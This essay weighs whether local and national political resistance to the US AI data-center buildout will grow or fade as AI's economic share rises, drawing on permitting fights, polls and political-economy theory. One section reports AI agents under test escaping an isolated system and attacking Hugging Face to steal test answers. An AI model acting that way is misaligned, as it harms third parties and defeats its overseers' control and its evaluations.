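# Whether Political Resistance to the AI Buildout Grows or Fades as AI Comes to Dominate the Economy

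## The AI buildout and who can stop or delay it

The AI buildout is the construction of the data centers, power supply, chip factories and, later, robot factories that AI depends on. It needs land, electricity and permission, and in the United States much of the permission comes from small public bodies such as township boards and county commissions. Two rival predictions describe how those bodies and their voters will respond as AI takes over more of the economy. One is that lost jobs, higher electricity bills and local fights will make the public resist more. The other is that AI's wealth, lobbying, persuasive power and strategic value will win consent or overcome opposition.

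### What companies are building

A data center is a group of buildings full of computers. AI companies use theirs for training, which makes a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users or for the company's own researchers. The computing capacity for both is called compute, and AI data centers pack it unusually tightly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that one modern rack of servers draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times the usual load in other data centers. It concludes that where these sites go depends far more on access to power than on closeness to users.

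Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). For all of 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses. The analyst firm TrendForce forecasts that capital spending by a wider group of nine American and Chinese cloud companies will reach $957 billion in 2026 and exceed $1.5 trillion in 2027, as reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

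As of May 2025, the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). The chip supply, however, depends heavily on foreign companies. Two Korean firms, Samsung and SK Hynix, account for roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory (Federal Reserve staff note, 2026). American fights over the buildout are therefore mostly about data centers and the power they use.

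The campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI runs its models on chips that Oracle owns, is an example of a large site. Workers began clearing the land in May 2024, and the first of eight buildings was running by late September 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates a completion date of about November 1, 2026 for the last two buildings, based on satellite images and the pace of the earlier ones. The full campus would then have taken a little under two and a half years to build. Its computing hardware can draw 824 megawatts, not counting cooling, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The capital cost is about $31 billion.

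Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts Abilene third, behind a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic (1,037 megawatts) and Colossus 2 in Tennessee (946 megawatts). The record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should pass 2,200 megawatts in 2028.

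Epoch AI estimates that a typical data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Land and buildings are cheap by comparison, but the chips can't generate revenue without a site that has power. That dependence gives a township board its leverage.

### The veto points, from farmland to operation

A data center developer in the United States must get permissions one at a time, because no single agency licenses the whole project. A veto point is any body or procedure that can stop or delay the project. Most kinds of veto point have been used in Saline Township, a Michigan farming community of 2,277 people southwest of Detroit. The developer Related Digital is building a 1.4-gigawatt campus there for Oracle and OpenAI. The campus is one of seven US sites in Stargate, a $500 billion program that Epoch AI surveys in *OpenAI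 Stargate* (2026).

A developer that has land also needs local zoning that permits its project. Related Digital and the landowners asked the Saline Township board to rezone the site, and sued when the board refused. Under Michigan law, a township can be liable for "exclusionary zoning" if its rules include a category of use, such as a type of industrial building, but its map assigns no land to that category. Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court* describes how Related Digital used this argument against the township. The township settled, and on October 15, 2025 the two sides filed a consent judgment, a settlement with the force of a court order, that let the project go ahead. Planet Detroit (2025) reported that the deal included $4 million for farmland preservation, $2 million for a community fund and $8 million for fire services.

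So a court undid the effect of a zoning refusal. Opponents in Saline have also gone to court, with less success so far. Kathryn Haushalter, a resident, asked to join the case to contest the settlement, and the judge turned her down in February 2026. Her lawyer told WXYZ, a Detroit television station, that the hearing dealt only with her right to take part, not with whether the judgment should stand. Planet Detroit reported that Haushalter and others also filed a separate complaint asking the court to order officials to do their legal duty.

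Many local governments have no rules written for data centers. Fortune (2026) found in January that some had no zoning, while others were considering waivers or drafting new ordinances at crowded meetings. One common response is a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to approving or building a class of projects. Research that Fortune (2026) published in June found that counties and cities were using short moratoriums where they lacked specific rules.

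Voters can sometimes challenge a project directly. Michigan's zoning law, for instance, lets township residents petition for a referendum on a zoning change. But the referendum applies only to changes enacted by a local board, and Saline's project got its permission through a court.

A developer who wants grid power also needs the utility to connect the site, which may require new lines, transformers or power plants. The state utility commission, which regulates what electricity monopolies charge, sets the terms. Its rulings matter to every ratepayer, meaning any household or business with a regulated electricity bill, because they affect who pays for the new equipment. DTE Energy, the local utility, will supply all of the Saline campus's power. The Michigan Public Service Commission could have held a contested case, in which outside parties submit testimony. It approved DTE's contracts without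 one, 48 days after the filing, according to Earthjustice's *Groups Ask Court to Overturn Rushed Approval of DTE’s Oracle Data Center*. Earthjustice and three other environmental groups have asked the Michigan Court of Appeals to overturn the approval.

Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site, as at least three of the seven Stargate campuses do or will. But this replaces one possible veto with another, because the federal Clean Air Act imposes major permitting requirements on facilities that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year. The Clean Water Act also limits what a site may discharge into rivers, and state agencies run their own environmental reviews. Planet Detroit reported that Michigan's environment department was responsible for deciding on a wetland permit in Saline, and that residents used the department's hearing to object to the loss of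 wetland and to possible pollution from the cooling system.

The Trump administration has tried to speed up federal permits for data centers, but Spotlight PA (2026) reports no clear acceleration, partly because most of the permits a data center needs are local.

Tax incentives work differently because a project can lawfully go ahead without them, so refusing one only takes money away. Refusal can also be a bargaining tool. *Local Interventions*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, an advocacy group critical of the industry, lists the value of a developer's tax breaks among the things a city should make public before it approves anything.

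These steps come in no fixed order, and it is hard to tell when they are over. Google wants to build a 1-gigawatt data center in Van Buren Township, near Detroit's airport. State regulators approved its power contracts around the start of October 2026 (Allnutt, 2026, *Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center*). Two weeks later, the township's planning commission approved the site plan, which House (2026) called the last major permitting hurdle in *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center*. By November, the state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, had petitioned the regulators to rehear the power case (The Alpena News, 2026, *Nessel challenges MPSC approval of DTE’s Google data center contracts*).

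Satellite images showed foundation work in Saline in March 2026, with completion expected in late 2028. The project has so far survived every challenge, but even failed challenges matter because delay is expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt US data center over twelve years. A one-year delay cost it $543 million, about 5.5% of its lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity cost $441 million, and losing typical state tax incentives cost $338 million. They call their conclusions tentative, since much of the relevant data is proprietary, and put more weight on the ranking than on any single figure. By comparison, the three payments in the Saline settlement total $14 million, for a campus about fourteen times the size of the modeled data center. Developers can evidently afford to pay a lot for speed, and an opponent with a weak legal case can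 still impose large costs by prolonging the case.

### What counts as resistance

"Resistance" can mean at least four things. It can mean opinion, such as what people tell pollsters about data centers, or organized opposition, such as groups, lawsuits and full meeting rooms. It can also mean law, such as a moratorium or a refused permit, or capacity that political opposition kept from being built.

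Organized opposition, changes in law and effects on capacity often occur separately. Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026) recounts how three commissioners in Box Elder County, Utah, approved a large data center project over the objections of hundreds of residents, who chanted "shame" at them. The residents' organized opposition had no effect on law or capacity. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centers, yet the Stargate site there remains on the program's list. In Saline, construction went ahead despite an initial legal refusal.

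Companies can also drop planned capacity for reasons unrelated to politics. OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene and chose to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft then took up the adjacent 900-megawatt site. Counting only OpenAI's withdrawal would have recorded a loss where there was none. A project defeated by local opposition may not be a net loss either, because the developer may build in the next county. An early and much-cited tally, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, makes losses harder to measure by adding together projects that opponents stopped and projects that may still be built.

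The most important measure for the future of AI is how much capacity goes unbuilt because of opposition. It is also the hardest to observe, because we have to guess what companies would have built otherwise. Opinion is much easier to measure, but we can learn less from it about construction.

### Takeoff, and what it would mean for AI to dominate

This question matters partly because takeoff may follow the present buildout. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, whether over months or decades. Two feedback loops could drive it. In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up the research that improves AI. In an industrial explosion, AI-run factories and robots build more factories and robots. An industrial explosion requires construction, so it cannot get far without land, power and permits. An intelligence explosion could begin inside existing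 data centers, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that the physical compute of the US AI sector roughly tripled in 2025. Drawing on earlier work, it also assumes that better algorithms triple what each unit of compute achieves in training every year. Multiplied together, these give about a ninefold annual gain. A complete halt to new capacity would end the growth in physical compute but leave the gains from algorithms, provided that research on algorithms does not need ever more compute for experiments. Researchers disagree about whether it does. Physical compute can also grow without new sites, since companies can put better chips into old buildings.

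AI can be called "economically dominant" when it does most of the work that people used to be paid for and accounts for the largest single share of output and of new investment. It is far from meeting any part of this definition. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US "AI GDP", the value of AI services and model training minus the electricity and labor that go into them, was about $250 billion in 2025. That is similar to the revenues of US passenger airlines and a little under 1% of the economy. Adjusted for quality, their measure grew more than 2,600% that year, but prices fell nearly as fast. The unadjusted figure seems more useful for political purposes because it is closer to the money that companies can spend on lobbying and governments can tax.

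AI's share of investment is larger, but still far from dominant. Spending on AI-related data centers, hardware and networking made up about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026). Private investment as a whole is a little under a fifth of US GDP, so AI made up roughly 4 or 5% of it. There is no comparable official figure for the share of paid work that AI does.

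The question is whether political resistance will stop or delay a growing or a shrinking fraction of the capacity that companies want to build as AI's share of output, investment and paid work rises toward dominance. The record up to December 2026 covers only the low end of that rise. Neither the mass job losses behind one prediction nor the enormous wealth behind the other has arrived at full scale, so the record is early evidence about both. That may change soon. AI GDP in current dollars grew about 145% a year in 2024 and 2025. Three more years at that rate would bring it to about $3.7 trillion in 2028, or roughly a tenth of the US economy, though this is an extrapolation, not a forecast.

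## The case that resistance grows as AI does

People who expect resistance to grow think the buildout creates opponents faster than it creates supporters. They describe a chain of events, each making the next more likely. Different writers describe different events in the chain, and Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, describes the most.

### How opposition would spread

The argument starts with data centers' neighbors, who get the noise, the power lines and the loss of farmland, while most of the users and shareholders who benefit live elsewhere. In a poll described in Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), 67% of voters opposed having data centers in their area, including 43% who strongly opposed it. Leicht told the podcast host Jordan Schneider, in *How AI becomes a political crisis*, that people accept a car plant because they know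 what it makes and that it brings jobs. They have no such experience of data centers, Leicht said, and project onto them their unease about what technology is doing to their lives. If Leicht is right, making data centers quieter would remove only part of the objection.

Job losses would then create opponents who don't live near a data center. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI* (2026) reported that 53% of Americans in June 2026 feared AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, with little variation by age, gender or education. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 62% to 75%.

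These fears are about the future, but Leicht thinks a few localized layoffs could be enough to make them a political issue. AI agents are especially good at the work of junior office staff. Governments can offer a displaced 55-year-old steelworker early retirement, but they have no equivalent for a graduate whose career never starts. Many voters have children who hope for office careers. Companies also have a motive to blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, which would make its effect look larger.

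A household with a high electricity bill, a parent whose child hands in homework written by ChatGPT and an unemployed accountant have separate complaints, but they can blame the same few companies. Time (2026) suggested that such concerns could merge into "a potent populist political force". This could happen even if the people involved don't agree about AI itself. Sun (2026), in *AI populism's warning shots*, expects most people who protest about AI or regulate it to care mainly about how it affects their existing beliefs and agendas.

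Politicians would have reason to lead such a coalition, since neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that few Americans saw either party as better at handling AI, and that 67% disapproved of President Trump's performance on it. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* (2026) described AI as a wedge issue that candidates of either party could use. *Artificial Debates* forecast that an opportunistic political force would build a professional and radical movement out of anti-AI feeling. Leicht expected most politicians to stay fairly quiet until the November 2026 midterms, study the results, and then act in 2027 because they feared facing another election without having done anything.

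Finally, opponents would learn from each other. A town can easily copy another town's ordinance, and advocacy groups such as the AI Now Institute already publish guides. Opponents may also notice that delay alone is expensive for a developer, even if the project is eventually approved. A larger buildout would mean more sites and more displaced workers, creating new opponents who start with better methods than earlier ones had.

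### The dockworkers and the next election

Leicht set out much of this case in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* in January 2025, when AI companies had just allied themselves with the incoming Republican administration and felt sure of its support. His main example was the American ports. By his account, port automation looked possible for about two months in 2024, until the longshoremen's union blocked it. The union succeeded even though automation promised large economic gains, rival countries had already automated, and the ports would no longer need the dockworkers once the machines were in place. Leicht argued that people who expect AI to overcome resistance are relying on very similar forces: economic gains, rivalry with China and the falling influence of displaced workers. He expected AI to produce many "longshoremen" of its own, who would be richer, more numerous and more visible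 than the originals.

The analogy is imperfect because dockworkers, though few, can close a port by striking, while graduates who can't find work have no such leverage. Leicht himself has since told Schneider that he expects many professions to lobby for laws requiring a human to do the work, but that AI-only firms and freely available models would get around those laws by providing something close to legal advice or accounting. He thinks such laws would delay automation but not prevent it.

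The port case seems a better guide to the buildout than to office work. A data center, like a port, stands in one place and needs other people's cooperation. Lawyers may be unable to stop software from drafting contracts, but they can vote against the data centers that run it.

Leicht also argued that political majorities are temporary, and that by allying with one party, AI companies had exposed themselves to a backlash when the other took power. Democrats might then cut support for AI while undoing Republican policies. Polls since then partly fit this argument. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats consider AI's risks very serious, against 29% of Republicans. But majorities hostile to AI can be temporary too, so this is an argument for instability more than for steadily growing resistance.

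### Stigma as a substitute for law

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller made an early version of the case in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. He argued that moral stigma could slow AI more than regulation would. People tend to treat harmful things as evil, and he expected unemployment, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to make people see AI that way. If AI research became shameful, researchers could move to other well-paid software jobs. Investors would avoid the field as some avoid tobacco and weapons, and banks, law firms and hardware suppliers would drop AI companies as clients to protect their reputations.

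Miller thought law would follow stigma, as the bans on chemical weapons followed public horror at their use in the First World War. He also thought stigma would reach further than law, because a regulator can punish only the violations it discovers, while people who consider something evil watch for it themselves.

Many Americans already distrust the AI industry, but money and talent have not left it. In September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Yet the largest American companies have kept raising their capital spending. Miller's prediction covers the period up to 2043, so it could still come true. A more serious problem for his prediction is that stigma is hard to maintain against something people use themselves. Fox News found that 54% of voters who used AI at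 least weekly favored having data centers in their area, compared with 32% of all voters.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Leicht's essay also warned about accidents, citing nuclear power, whose growth in the United States stalled after the accident at Three Mile Island. The AI industry had its own accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a supposedly isolated system and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, according to the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed on July 21 that its models were responsible, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The research institute METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part over six days, the Washington Examiner's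 *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported. Anthropic and Meta then checked their own models and found similar break-ins.

Politicians reacted within weeks. The Center for AI Safety reported that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down their systems. Many members of Congress wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic asking for details, and one of them, Greg Casar, asked the Speaker of the House to schedule hearings with the heads of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders called on the heads of three companies to pause AI development.

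Public opinion moved much less. The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked Americans in March and September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In March, 55% expected more harm (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). In September, 53% did.

Some other polls suggest a rise. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) put the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society at 39% in September, up from 36% in August and the highest since the question was first asked in March. But the margin of error was 3 points, and both surveys came after the break-in. There was also other alarming news in September, including AI companies' own calls for slower development. Polls on the speed of AI development are even less useful. In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that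 AI was developing too fast, and in October 64% told the Associated Press and its polling partner NORC the same. Because the pollsters differ, the gap is not good evidence of a fall.

The effect may have been small partly because most people already had a low opinion of the industry. In March, 74% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). The accident also didn't make rogue AI the public's main fear. In September, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous agents.

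So the break-in gave officials a reason to act on worries the public already had. But their main proposals were about how companies control their models, and the Kill Switch Act would not stop anyone from building a data center. Three Mile Island was different because a reactor failed when the industry wanted to build more reactors. People living near a proposed reactor could picture the same accident there, whereas a hacking incident isn't tied to a place in that way. A worse accident could still halt construction, but the July break-in is weak evidence that accidents in general will.

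### Where the chain could break

Hostile opinion often fails to become law. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* distinguishes anxiety from backlash, which it defines as including concrete demands for punitive policies, and argues that the United States is not close to a backlash because most people don't care much about AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found before the break-in that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. Sun wrote in April that AI was rising in importance to voters faster than any other issue, which is consistent with Jain's finding because an issue can rise quickly from a very low level.

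Public concern about AI hasn't grown steadily with AI either. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. It was still 52% in June 2026, after three years in which AI became far more capable and companies built at record speed. This is probably the hardest fact for supporters of the prediction to explain. They can reply that organized opposition may grow while opinion stays flat, because people who already dislike AI start coming to meetings. That is plausible, but the growth would then depend on organizers, who can tire or lose interest. A pollster quoted by Fox News called opposing data centers "a short-term win" for politicians.

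The opponents also want different things. A resident who objects to a site may be content if the developer moves it to the next county, but someone who fears human extinction gains nothing from that. In September, 30% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, while 47% preferred that they slow down. These people can oppose the same project for different reasons, but they would have trouble agreeing on a bill. Leicht was unsure whether the worries about AI would come together or die "three separate deaths".

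Workers are also hard to organize because they don't know which of them will lose out. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political science paper, shows that forecasts of which jobs are vulnerable differ widely.

Party politics could divide the coalition too. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI would end humanity. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If opposition to AI becomes associated with one party, it may grow stronger in the states that party runs and weaker everywhere else, and developers can choose to build in the other states.

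The chain may also be too slow, because it depends on elections, and congressional elections happen only every two years. If takeoff lasted months, most of it could be over before voters could respond.

### What would show that resistance is growing

The current anger is consistent with resistance either growing or fading later, so it doesn't show which will happen. If resistance grows as AI's share of the economy rises, opponents should stop or delay a larger fraction of planned capacity even while developers offer more money, and each town should ask for more than the last one got. If it fades, payments should settle at a level companies can easily afford, and the fraction stopped or delayed should shrink.

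Leicht thinks companies can probably buy off purely local opposition, but doubts this would work with states or Congress. A lasting statewide moratorium would therefore be better evidence for his view than any number of county ones. Votes against construction in places that have many displaced office workers but no data centers would also be better evidence, because developers have no reason to pay those places.

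The two views may differ most about people who use AI often. These users are now among the few groups that favor data centers, and on the rival view, opposition should fade as more people use AI often. If resistance grows with AI, regular use should stop making people more favorable to data centers once AI threatens their own jobs. The first sign would be falling support among frequent users in occupations where AI is replacing staff.

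## The case that wealth and power dissolve resistance

People who predict that resistance will fade think AI companies and friendly governments will have more and more ways to get sites built, even if neighbors object and the public never comes to like AI. Companies could compensate the people they harm. Pension funds, treasuries and daily routines could come to depend on AI. The industry could lobby lawmakers and use AI to persuade voters, and national governments could cite security to override local refusals. States and companies that no longer need workers might also stop listening to them.

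These routes differ in whether people consent and why. Some people consent because they decide that AI is worth its drawbacks to them, while others still object but accept a payment. Companies or governments can also get consent by changing people's minds in ways those people would reject if they understood them. Officials no longer need consent when construction can go ahead over everyone's objections.

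The number of finished data centers doesn't show whether public consent was bought, manufactured, or no longer needed by officials. Bought consent may end when the payments stop, and manufactured consent may collapse if people learn how it was produced. Where officials no longer need consent, the public can stay hostile for years without slowing construction.

### What it would cost to pay a county

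Suppose a company wants to build a one-gigawatt data center campus in a county of 40,000 households and offers each household $5,000 a year, or $200 million a year in total. Epoch AI estimates that such a campus costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, with the cost of chips and buildings spread over their useful lives. The payments would equal about 2.4% of that yearly cost. If the chips last only three years, the yearly cost rises to $13 billion and the share falls to 1.5%. If they last seven, the cost is $7 billion and the share is 2.9%.

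A company might gladly make these payments to avoid a fight. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the cost of a one-year delay for 100 megawatts of capacity. Scaled up to a gigawatt, that cost is about $5.4 billion, which would cover the payments for 27 years.

The $8.5 billion is also roughly the revenue the campus needs to break even. If its costs stay the same and its revenue rises, the payments become easier to afford:

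| Yearly revenue of the campus | Payments as a share of revenue | Payments as a share of what is left after costs |
|---|---|---|
| $8.5 billion | 2.4% | nothing is left |
| $10 billion | 2.0% | 13% |
| $17 billion | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| $85 billion | 0.24% | 0.26% |

Industry revenue growth doesn't necessarily move a campus down this table. If revenue grows because companies build more campuses, each new campus must pay its own county, and the share of revenue going to counties stays the same. That share shrinks only if revenue per gigawatt rises, which competition may prevent. By Korinek and McKelvey's estimates, physical compute grew faster than AI GDP in 2025, so the value per unit of compute did not rise that year.

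### Where the sum fails

A lawsuit needs only one plaintiff. If 99% of the households accepted the money, the other 400 could still sue, and in Saline a resident went to court after the township had settled. An owner whose land lies in the path of a power line can also hold out for far more than $5,000, because delay costs the company billions.

Many people with a grievance live outside the county. They may share its electricity grid or lose work to the models that run there. Paying a million households at the same rate would cost $5 billion a year, more than half the cost of the campus. Paying all of the roughly 130 million households in the United States would cost $650 billion a year, over two and a half times the country's AI GDP in 2025. If AI GDP grew at its recent rate for three more years, it would reach $3.7 trillion, and the same payments would take about 18% of it.

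So national compensation becomes affordable only after AI has grown enormously, and it would have to come through taxes. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* compares several proposals, including a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone that Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton have both endorsed. But people would have to accept the construction first and trust that the money would follow.

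That trust is a weak point. *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that powerful groups block new technologies because nobody can credibly promise to compensate them afterwards. A county can reduce this problem with a contract and money held in escrow, though it loses its main leverage once the campus has its permits. A displaced accountant has no such contract and depends on every future Congress to keep paying.

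Some people also have objections that money can't resolve. Standard theories predict that workers who lose income to technology will vote for redistribution, yet many have turned to the populist right. *What is Work For?* (2026) examines whether this is partly because people value work for more than the pay. If it is, a check would replace only part of what a job gave them. Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone has even less reason to take the $5,000. The arithmetic can't replace field evidence on how communities respond to real offers.

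### Dependence, lobbying, persuasion and security

People can come to depend on the buildout without agreeing to a bargain. A retirement fund that holds shares in the largest American companies loses money if the buildout stops, and so do its members, including those who dislike data centers. Frequent users of AI already view data centers more favorably than other people do.

Governments could also come to depend on AI for revenue. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider a stage at which autonomous AI systems produce most economic value and absorb a growing share of resources, so that taxes on human consumption may no longer raise enough. They treat taxing the AI systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to catch. Taking more now leaves less to grow and be taxed later, so the best rate depends on how patient people are. A government that relied on this revenue would have its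 own reason to protect AI's growth, since halting construction would cut its future income.

Lobbying can work without majority support. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a loop in which companies use their wealth to shape policy and opinion, and friendlier policy then makes them wealthier. Its historical example is the tobacco industry's decades-long campaign. Tobacco companies eventually lost much of their public standing, but AI companies would not need to hold off resistance for decades if takeoff were fast. Election spending is one way they could delay it.

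Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to find and exploit psychological weaknesses more efficiently than earlier technologies did, before societies learn to recognize the methods. AI might manufacture consent this way, but experiments are needed to establish whether it can durably change political opinions.

The security argument is that rivalry between states will defeat any attempt to hold AI back. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) put it most strongly in *The future of AI is already written*, which they wrote for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work and so has an interest in the conclusion. They say countries could restrict nuclear energy because coal and gas were adequate substitutes, while nuclear weapons spread because they had no substitute. They argue that AI is more like the weapons. Besiroglu and Erdil had made the same comparison in *Explosive growth from AI automation*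 (2023).

But they concede that governments may be able to delay such a technology. This is a large concession, because a delay of a few years could change how fast takeoff goes and who is prepared for it. Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, rejected their determinism altogether in *Technocalvinism*, arguing that people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others.

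### When power no longer depends on people

In the routes described so far, companies or governments still want something from the public. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which they no longer do. They argue that people influence a state explicitly, through votes and protests, and implicitly, because the state needs their taxes, their work and their service as soldiers, police and officials. It therefore has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. They think this need may matter more than elections, and that it is hard to notice because no society has ever been without it.

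AI could gradually remove governments' need for their citizens' cooperation. If AI systems produce most output, taxes on their profits replace taxes on wages. Automated police and armies can't refuse orders as human ones can, and automated surveillance could break up protests before they grow. Elections might continue, but officials would rely on AI to write and carry out laws, and voters would find it harder to understand or challenge what the government does. This could happen without anyone planning it, if companies and states each adopt AI because their competitors do.

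Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution could make the problem worse, because citizens who live on state payments no longer fund the state, and the state gains power over them by being able to withdraw the money. They argue that payments that won public consent at first could therefore help create a state that doesn't need it.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Rudolf Laine make the related argument that states and large organizations care about ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in money through taxes or profits, and they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. In their view, AI that replaces workers removes the financial reason, so governments and companies gain nothing from schools or wages and, by default, stop paying for them. Drago and Laine would take a shift in government revenue toward the pattern of oil states as a sign that the curse had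 begun. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil supplied about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

### The evidence from oil states

Both works draw on research into rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing their citizens. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviews hundreds of studies and concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Between 1960 and the time of the review, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became democratic. Ross finds that most of the evidence contradicts the minority of researchers who think the pattern is a statistical artifact.

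The evidence on existing democracies is much weaker. Some of the studies Ross reviewed found that oil stabilized them, and others found no such effect. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* points out that Norway, Canada and Denmark have stayed stable democracies, and that the oil-rich countries of Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbors. Drago and Laine accept that strong institutions can break the curse, with Norway as their main example.

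Even dictators with oil wealth sometimes spend it on the public. Drago and Laine compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109 per thousand in 2010. They cite research by Eibl and Hertog that attributes generosity like Oman's to rulers' fear of revolt, but argue that rulers can reverse it and that AI surveillance would remove the fear.

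For the United States, then, oil is a poor guide to whether a rich democracy would stop answering to its voters. The oil cases can't rule it out, because Norwegians kept their jobs after the oil discoveries and still staffed their own police and ministries. No democracy has yet reached the point where the state can do without its citizens' work.

### Who blocks a new technology

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory supports the rival prediction in one respect. They argue that people who lose money from a technology but have no political power can't stop it. The Luddites, skilled weavers whom machines put out of work, failed for this reason. People who have power and expect to keep it don't want to stop the technology, because they can allow it and tax it. Groups block a technology when they have power and fear losing it.

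Their model has a monopolist that controls the government and must decide whether to keep out a rival with better technology. It blocks the rival if

(q − s)T + M − sR > C

Here q is the chance that the monopolist stays in power if it blocks, and s is the chance if it doesn't. T is what it can collect from citizens while in power, M is its profit from the old technology, R is what it could raise by taxing the new one, and C is the cost of blocking. If its power is safe either way, q and s both equal 1, and the monopolist never blocks a technology good enough that R exceeds M. As s falls, blocking becomes more attractive.

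Acemoglu and Robinson use railways as their example. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometers of track and the Russian empire had 501. British landowners expected to keep control of politics and did not resist industry. Russia's rulers feared that industry would bring political change, and they held it back until they lost the Crimean War and saw how vulnerable their backwardness had made them. Acemoglu and Robinson call these explanations speculative, but the Russian case also supports the security route, since military danger outweighed the rulers' fear of political change.

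The theory suggests that national leaders will favor the AI buildout as long as they expect to tax and control it, but would turn against it if AI companies began to rival the state. Unlike the Luddites, the public today can vote. If voters expect their votes to keep counting, they should prefer taxing AI to stopping it, which favors the compensation route. If they come to believe the theory of Kulveit and colleagues that they will lose their leverage, s falls, and they have reason to block construction now, while they still can.

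### Votes after wages

The main reply to that theory is that people who lose their wages can still vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, argues that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. They could bar it from critical sectors, make companies earn the right to grow, or direct its profits to people who lost their jobs. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that if AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to human owners of capital, whom governments can tax. Its author thinks the likelier danger is that power concentrates in a small elite, and that people could respond to a gradual problem as it emerged.

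A reader commenting on *Give AIs a stake in the future*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, objects that groups which lost all economic power but kept political power seem rare or nonexistent, and mentions the European aristocracy. Acemoglu and Robinson's account of Britain offers a rough timescale. Landowners' rents were falling from the 1870s, but the House of Lords protected their interests until after 1906. The landowners still had some wealth, so the comparison probably overstates how long voters would keep power. Still, a lag of about three decades would be long enough for voters to shape a takeoff that lasted years.

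Voters will probably keep much of their power during the period that matters most for the buildout. The state will still need taxpayers, soldiers and electricians while companies are building the systems that might replace them. If mass unemployment comes in that period, the people who lose their jobs will be angry and still able to vote. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* says popular resistance is likely in those conditions.

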